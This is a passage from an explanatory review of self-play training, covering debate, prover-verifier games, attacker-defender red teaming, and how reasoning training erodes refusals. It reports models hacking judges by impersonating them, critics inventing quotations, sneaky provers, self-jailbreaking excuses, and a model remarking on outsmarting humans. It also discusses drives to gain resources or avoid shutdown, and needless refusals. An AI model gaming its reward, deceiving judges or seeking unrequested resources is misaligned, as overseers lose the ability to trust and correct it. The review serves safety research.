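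Rewarding the proposer for difficulty made little difference. With s as the solve rate, the reward was 1 − 1.8s for bugs that the solver fixed sometimes, −0.8 for those it fixed always or never, and −1 for those that failed the checks. A simpler reward of 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy, and that a single number gives too little information about what makes a bug hard. A model that practised only on bugs saved from earlier runs improved less than one that generated new bugs during training.

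## Debate and red teaming, self-play games designed for safety

Lean can check a proof and a test suite can check a bug fix, but no program can check whether a long report is honest or a plan is safe. People have to judge such answers, and they may miss the flaws in a more capable system's work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using self-play to help them. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Other researchers have since used self-play for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. One model plays both the attacker and the defender.

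### Two copies in front of a judge

In a debate, two players each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The game is zero-sum, and a judge decides which player gave the most true and useful information. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point but can assess both. If the claim holds, each player does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues compared debate to AlphaZero's games, where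 a novice who cannot assess the moves can still see which side wins.

They also drew an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone. One adviser lets the judge also settle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. Two opposing advisers who play perfectly let the judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

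Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six:

1. Alice has to split her total, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says there are two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the first.
3. She says there is one in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12. Bob again disputes the first.
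4. She now has to claim that 9 or 10 is prime, and the judge can easily check that neither is.

For numbers up to a billion, 30 such halvings are enough. But Bob has to know the true counts to find the false half, and computing them may take an enormous number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest player needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest player who can take exponentially more. The analogy also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake on the final check.

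### Handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit |
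|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player had a clear advantage, especially when the liar had to commit to a digit at the start. But the liar could not invent pixels the way a liar in an ordinary argument can invent facts. The players also chose their moves by tree search, without any training. The experiment therefore shows that honesty usually wins this game when both sides play well, but it does not show that self-play would teach a model to be honest.

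### Does winning reward persuasion?

The main objection to debate is that a model trained to convince a judge may learn to persuade instead of telling the truth. Irving and colleagues raised this themselves, acknowledging that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. They replied that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach an agent to fool whatever scores it. They argued that rewarding both players for apparent honesty would be worse, because the players could agree on a consistent lie, and that the judge therefore needs an opponent who is rewarded for exposing the lie.

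This reply depends on the judge, because Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues regarded whether people judge well enough as an open empirical question.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested the effect of training models to win debates. Two copies of Llama-3-8B debated questions about a short story, one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Speeches earned more reward when they made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. After training, the model's win rate against its other versions rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

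As a control, the team trained a consultant, which argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before training, while the trained consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer. The debater's gains also carried over to a different judge much more reliably than the consultant's, which suggests that the consultant had learned to persuade one particular judge.

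The next comparison explains where the benefit came from:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from the judge seeing the case for both answers. The judge did almost as well with two consultants, who could not reply to each other, as with a debate. Single-round debates, which also left no room for replies, worked as well as two-round debates. The experiment therefore supports training against an opponent, but offers little evidence that the advantage came from refuting lies.

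Results also differ between human and AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, without training it to debate. About half the judges started with a false belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, which is still not far above guessing, but did not improve when they heard a single consultant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

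Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is capable enough. Some of the judges that failed to benefit summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. The judge's capability matters for training because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so models must do some of the judging.

### Debate training and reward hacking

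*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that debate helps during training. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post with the same title that much of what people want from AI is hard to check automatically, such as code that passes its tests and is also easy to maintain.

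The Google DeepMind team nevertheless used mathematics problems, because reference answers let them measure when the judge was wrong. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed as the judge and voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Debate training never used the reference answers.

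| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the reference answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and debate helped more later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. This is valuable because on a task without reference answers, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

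However, Bob learned to nitpick rather than criticize honestly. In one version, his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, so he nitpicked just as he did when told to attack. The rewards also overrode a prompt telling Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned to solve the problems correctly.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but could stop him from explaining a subtle error. They think a model will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict the players. In a separate test with a much weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him.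 Giving Alice a chance to reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which the player answering the question became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge. An opponent can thus make persuasion less rewarding for the answering player, but may start to mislead the judge itself.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

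Prover-verifier games address the related problem of solutions that are correct but hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and the sneaky prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, the verifier trained on solutions from both provers, marked right or wrong using known answers. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, but fewer than a model trained only to get the right answer. The team calls this loss of accuracy in exchange for clarity a legibility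 tax. The method also needs known answers during training, whereas debate is meant to work without them.

### An attacker and a defender in one model

Attacker-defender games use self-play to strengthen a model's refusals, which self-play on reasoning tasks can weaken. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. As defender, it has to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. A separate model, WildGuard, classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused.

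The defender earns points for giving a harmless response and for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer. The attacker's score for the outcome is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. If every request were harmful, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. Separate rewards, which are not zero-sum, encourage both sides to use the required format and encourage the attacker to preserve the original request's intent.

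Liu and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this game, in which a refusal scores zero and a harmful response scores less. They proved that, at equilibrium, no request can draw out a response that scores below zero. If one could, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The guarantee covers only responses that the judging model labels as harmful, and real training may not reach an equilibrium.

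The table shows results before and after training for three models that had already received ordinary safety training. The first two tests use disguised harmful requests, so lower scores are better. The third uses harmless requests, and the last measures the win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 67.5% → 21.4% |
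| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.8% → 96.0% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Conversation win rate | 33.4% → 34.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

These improvements are large, but many attacks still work. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95 per cent matches Llama's result on undisguised requests, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. An automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 80 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent.

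Training the attacker along with the defender made the defender harder to jailbreak and the attacks more varied. When Qwen2.5-14B trained only as a defender against fixed attacks, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak stayed at 50.5 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play.

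Improving safety through self-play alone made Qwen2.5-14B worse at conversation, reducing its win rate from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Adding training on the model's own earlier answers to ordinary requests restored the win rate but raised the WildJailbreak rate from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent.

Safety Self-Play, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, uses a simpler game with only harmful goals. A judge gives each response a score S from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

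r_attacker = (S − 1) / 4

r_defender = (5 − S) / 4

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1. A score of 2, for example, gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The system also stores cases where either side did badly and returns to them later, favouring those with low rewards and those it has seldom replayed.

The success rates of six published attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39–95 per cent to 1–3 per cent. Without the stored failures, the rates were 4–6 per cent. Self-RedTeam was tested with different attacks and judges, so its figures cannot be compared with these to determine which method is safer.

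Ordinary ability suffered more clearly here:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, GSM8K | 91.6 → 87.2 | 84.5 → 75.3 |
| Programming, HumanEval | 84.8 → 78.0 | 72.6 → 65.0 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 79.5 → 72.6 | 73.0 → 69.4 |

All three models that Wang and colleagues tested got worse on all six ability tests after training, by 1.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers describe the models' abilities as largely preserved, and most of the scores are higher than with rival defences. The trained models also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. Rival defences led to even more refusals, but the paper gives no figure for the untrained models. The game doesn't discourage needless refusals, because a defender that refuses every request earns the maximum reward.

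### A judge that both players can exploit

Debate and red teaming replace the fixed rules of AlphaZero's games with a judge that makes mistakes, and training rewards whichever player learns to exploit them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that models can learn to do this even without an opponent. Zhou trained Qwen3 models by self-play on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answers. On grade-school mathematics, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise warns that such judges are easy to exploit when they have had no training or examples for the task.

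An opponent helps only if the judge can recognise the mistakes that the opponent points out. In DeepMind's experiment, Alice exploited the judge when she played alone, and Bob did so when he could write at length. In a red-teaming game, a judge that mistakes a harmful response for a safe one rewards the defender for giving it and lowers the attacker's reward for eliciting it. This pushes the attacker towards other attacks, so training may never correct the fault. The exploit against KataGo showed up as lost games, but a fault that the judge cannot detect is scored as a success.

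Testing with other judges can reveal some of these errors. Self-RedTeam's improvements also appeared on several tests scored by models other than WildGuard, which is good evidence that the defender had not merely learned to get good scores from WildGuard. These tests would still miss any errors that all the judges share.

Using several judges in a debate is another possible safeguard. Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, a larger gain than debate produced with a single judge. With AI judges, none of the group methods produced a significant improvement, even when the researchers added more judges.

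## What happens to safety behaviour after self-play training

Self-play on coding tasks neither rewards nor punishes a model for refusing harmful requests, because the tasks contain none. Zhao and colleagues still reported a safety concern with Absolute Zero, which they called the "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training, the version based on Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the proposer, planned in its reasoning to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would puzzle machine learning models. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

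Most of this has an ordinary explanation in the proposer's prompt, which describes the task as writing a program that takes deep reasoning to work out, as an IQ test for a "test subject". Trying to outsmart the test subject is close to following these instructions. The model added the remark about less intelligent humans itself, but language models are trained on plenty of fiction in which machines talk like this.

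Zhao and colleagues saw several such passages from the Llama model but did not measure whether they became more common during training. They concluded that self-play reduces the human work of writing tasks but still needs oversight. They also said they had not addressed how to manage self-improving systems safely. One odd passage from a small model is very little evidence of whether self-play makes models less safe. Testing that requires giving a model many harmful requests before and after training.

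### Four Absolute Zero models before and after training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran this test on four released Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They used four collections of harmful requests, without trying to disguise any of them:

- HarmBench, with 400 requests.
- HEx-PHI, with 300 requests in 10 prohibited categories.
- SALAD-Bench, with about 21,000 requests.
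- RedCode-Gen, with 160 instructions to write malicious code, which only the coder models received.

For the first three, the table shows the safe rate, which is the percentage of responses that another model judged safe. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the refusal rate, also as a percentage.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
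| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell after training. The smallest fall, for the 7B base model on HEx-PHI, was a difference of only eight requests and could be due to chance. SALAD-Bench is much larger, so chance in the choice of requests cannot explain the falls of 6 to 9 points there. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

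Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the 7B base and coder models for 200 steps, measuring the HarmBench safe rate every 10 steps. The smoothed curves trended downwards throughout. They concluded that the damage builds up gradually, so stopping early would limit it but also give up some of the gain in reasoning.

### Harmless tasks, and a larger fall without self-play

One possible cause is that the proposer had started to write harmful tasks, which the reward could encourage. Suppose the solver refuses a harmful task in six of its eight attempts and solves it in the other two. The solve rate is 0.25, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.75, while the solver loses reward for each refusal. The proposer would then learn to set such tasks, and the solver would learn to stop refusing them.

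Shao and colleagues found no sign of this. When they examined the problems and solutions from self-play, they saw ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content.

They then tested whether the self-play method itself was responsible. They collected all the problems that the 7B coder model had solved correctly during self-play, then used supervised learning to train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the stored solutions, with no proposer and no reward.

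| 7B coder model | Safe rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% |
| After self-play | 63.5% |
| After supervised training on the same tasks | 52.25% |

The paper does not name the benchmark for this comparison, but the self-play figure matches the one for HarmBench, so the table uses the model's HarmBench score as the starting value.

Supervised training lowered the safe rate by about 18 points and self-play by 7. Shao and colleagues suggested that a main cause might be optimisation pressure, the push towards better performance on a task, but this explanation is broad because all training involves such pressure. The supervised result shows that a model can lose safe behaviour without a proposer, an opponent or a reward to exploit. The comparison is too limited to show that self-play generally reduces safe behaviour less, because it covered only one model and the two kinds of training may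 have changed that model by different amounts.

### What "safe" means for a model that never learned to refuse

All four Qwen models in these tests were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants or to refuse harmful requests. They probably learned to refuse some requests from text in their original training data. But a base model can also give a safe response by accident, for example by misunderstanding a request or answering it too badly to be useful.

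The scoring for HEx-PHI makes it more likely that a model's safe rate will fall because the model has become more capable, even if it is as willing to refuse as before. A judging model rated each response from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. A response rated 4 contains prohibited content but does not fully do what the user wanted. If training makes the model better at following instructions, some of these responses may move from 4 to 5 and be counted as unsafe.

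Another experiment by Shao and colleagues shows this problem clearly. SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising tasks that a curriculum generator makes harder as the agent improves. On a safety test of 140 cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent after training. In one case, the user told it to ask a chatbot a question, but the browser showed a fake version of the chatbot's website. Before training, the agent clicked on the text box and then got stuck. After training, it could complete the task and clicked through to a malicious page. Shao and colleagues described this as a loss of risk awareness, but the original agent may have been safer only because it was less capable.

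A user whose agent clicks on a malicious page has the same problem whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that never recognised the danger needs to learn to do so, whereas one that has stopped refusing needs a way to keep the refusals it already had. SEAgent also showed the second problem, carrying out harmful instructions that it had explicitly refused before training.

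The RedCode-Gen figures are harder to explain by incompetence because they count only clear refusals, not useless code, so the coder models did refuse less after self-play training. However, they had refused less than a third of these requests before it.

For developers, it may matter more whether a model still responds to safety training after self-play. After self-play, Shao and colleagues trained the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of responses to prefer the safer one in each pair. Its HarmBench safe rate had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent after self-play, and the safety training raised it to 62.75 per cent. Out of 400 responses, that is a loss of 18 safe ones and a recovery of 13. The researchers called this insufficient, but 64 per cent was never an adequate level of safety. It would be more useful to give the original base model the same safety training and compare the safety of the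 two models.

### Refusals in models with safety training

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoided the difficulty with base models by starting from three models that already refused almost every harmful request. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a method that improves mathematical reasoning through self-generated problems. They measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. These are the results for EVOL-RL:

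| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar pattern. In both cases, the model at first refused almost all harmful requests, but its refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70 to 75 per cent. When the team continued training Gemma for 5,000 steps, its safety score fell further, to 61.2 per cent.

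This is stronger evidence than the Absolute Zero results on base models. These models started with a refusal rate of 99 per cent, so they had clearly learned to refuse, and they then did so much less often. The effect also appeared in three model families, so it is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of Qwen.

The exact figures in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same final score, 69.85 per cent, for two different models, and two different values for an important setting of its proposed remedy. These slips do not affect the general pattern, which also appeared in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

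### Holding the refusal features in place

The remedy tries to preserve the parts of a model that produce refusals while leaving the rest free to change. Liu and colleagues used transcoders, which are separate small networks that translate a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a refusal. If f is a feature's activity and π the probability of refusing, the estimate is

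f × ∂ log π / ∂f

The second factor measures how much the log probability of refusing changes when the feature becomes slightly more active. A feature gets a high score if it is active on harmful requests and increasing its activation makes a refusal more likely.

The researchers scored features on 1,429 prompts from three collections and kept those that mattered in all three. They called these features, less than 2 per cent of the total, the safety circuit. When they switched the circuit off in the Llama model, its refusal rate on AdvBench, which they had not used to find the circuit, fell from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect.

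During self-play, the program adds a penalty whenever these features move away from their original activity on a set of reference prompts. The training objective becomes

self-play reward − λ × penalty

where λ sets how strongly the method protects the circuit. In a simple approximation from the paper, the penalty for one feature is (f − f₀)² / 2σ², where f₀ is its original activity and σ is the usual spread. With σ equal to 1, a feature that drifts from 3 to 2 costs 0.5, and one that drifts from 3 to 1 costs 2. Small changes are therefore cheap and large ones expensive.

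The method kept refusals above 95 per cent in all three model families, at little cost in ability:

| Model and length of training | Safety, ordinary training | Safety, anchored | Ability, ordinary training | Ability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9 | 98.5 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2 | 95.8 | 45.8 | 45.4 |

A more conventional approach, adding a reward for safe responses, slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in ability.

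The main drawback of anchoring was needless refusals. Liu and colleagues reported that the models refused fewer than 18 per cent of 1,000 harmless requests, which could still be about one in six. Stronger anchoring led to more of these refusals. The ability scores do not measure them because those scores come from reasoning benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if the total penalty stays below ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most C√ε, for some constant C. This guarantee is of limited practical use because the paper gives no value for C. It also assumes that refusals depend mainly on the safety circuit, but Llama still refused nearly half the requests with the circuit switched off, so other features must contribute.

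### Is self-play to blame?

Ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and the usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes parameters that older abilities depend on, and nothing in the new task corrects the damage. A model trained only on coding problems, for example, gets no practice in refusing. On this view, self-play would weaken refusals only because it lacks safety examples.

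Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, provide strong evidence that harmless reasoning training is enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to models before and after training on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time, and the trained models did so between 60 and 95 per cent of the time. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained by imitating worked solutions, by reinforcement learning or by both. In one case, 1,000 training examples were enough to cause the increase.

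When Yong and Bach asked these models to classify requests as safe or unsafe, the models still labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the harmful ones correctly. But their reasoning often included an invented excuse to comply, such as that the user might be a security professional or that the request was only hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and argue that it differs from simply forgetting which requests are harmful.

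The researchers tested this by examining the internal activity of one model. Reasoning training had made the model more inclined to comply, and its activity indicated that it treated the request as less harmful after writing an excuse. When the researchers artificially increased the activity associated with harmfulness, the model began to refuse again. So it could still refuse, but its reasoning had kept it from doing so. Self-jailbreaking cannot explain every failure, though, because many harmful answers were not preceded by such an excuse.

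Whether the cause is forgetting or self-jailbreaking, training a model to refuse should help. Yong and Bach found that a model trained with just 50 examples of safety reasoning in its data refused over 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. This seems more effective than the 1,000 pairs Shao and colleagues used, but Yong and Bach started from a model that could already refuse harmful requests and added the examples during training, while Shao and colleagues tried to repair a base model afterwards.

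None of these studies tested adding 50 safety examples to a self-play loop. Doing so would be technically simple, but the method would then use some human data. Attacker-defender training could generate more safety practice automatically, but it needs a reliable judge and also reduces the model's ability.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main cause is narrow training on harmless tasks, and self-play is one form of such training. To test this properly, researchers would train three copies of the same safety-trained model on coding, one with self-play, one with reinforcement learning on human-written problems, and one with supervised learning. They would then compare the copies' refusals after each had improved at coding by the same amount. If the self-play copy lost more of its refusal behaviour than the others, something specific to self-play would have to explain the difference.

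Self-play could still make the problem worse in practice, even if it is not the underlying cause. Developers can inspect a fixed set of tasks before training and decide where to add safety examples. Self-play creates its tasks during training, so developers cannot inspect them beforehand, and the loop can run for as long as it produces new ones. Gemma continued to lose refusals over 5,000 steps, which suggests that longer training without correction adds risk.

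### Could rewarding improvement create a goal of self-improvement?

Another worry is that the proposer might learn to treat self-improvement as a goal. Zhao and colleagues describe the learnability reward as capturing the model's expected improvement from training on a task, so training may reward the model for making itself better.

The worry builds on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives". He argued that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to improve itself whatever its final goal was. A system built to win at chess, for example, would win more games if it became better at planning. For similar reasons, it might try to obtain more computing power or avoid being switched off. Omohundro treated self-improvement as a means to some other goal, but a learnability reward might make it a goal in its own right, even in a system that had not worked out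 why improvement would be useful.

Agents can learn goals that their designers did not intend, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is instead of finding the cheese. By analogy, a proposer might learn to value something that usually accompanies its reward, such as its own improvement. Such a model might later seek extra training or resources that its users did not ask for.

Absolute Zero's designers chose its reward to promote improvement, but the reward measures only difficulty.

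The reward also changes the model's parameters whether or not the model knows about it. The prompt asks for a difficult and original program, and a habit of writing such programs is enough to earn the reward. A general desire to become more capable is a more complicated explanation for the same behaviour, and training gives no obvious reason to prefer it.

This reply is weaker for SOAR, because the teacher's reward is the measured improvement of a student that started as a copy of the same model. Even so, the teacher could earn that reward by learning which questions tend to help the student, without representing the student as itself or having any goal for it. The worry becomes more plausible if a model understands how its training works and can reason that its questions will change a future version of itself. "Improve the next version" could then be a simple description of what the reward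 favours.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested whether their models had a goal of self-improvement. Refusal rates also fall in models that were never rewarded for proposing tasks, so the fall is not evidence of such a goal. The "uh-oh moment" is not evidence either, because the passage was about setting a hard puzzle and did not mention getting better at anything.

To test the idea more directly, researchers could train copies of one model as proposers, rewarding some for difficulty and others for measured improvement, and train a control group only as solvers. They could then give all the copies unrelated work that gave them a chance to obtain extra training or computing power the work did not require. If the copies rewarded for improvement took that chance more often than the others, especially when it made their assigned work worse, that would be evidence that the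 reward had become a goal.
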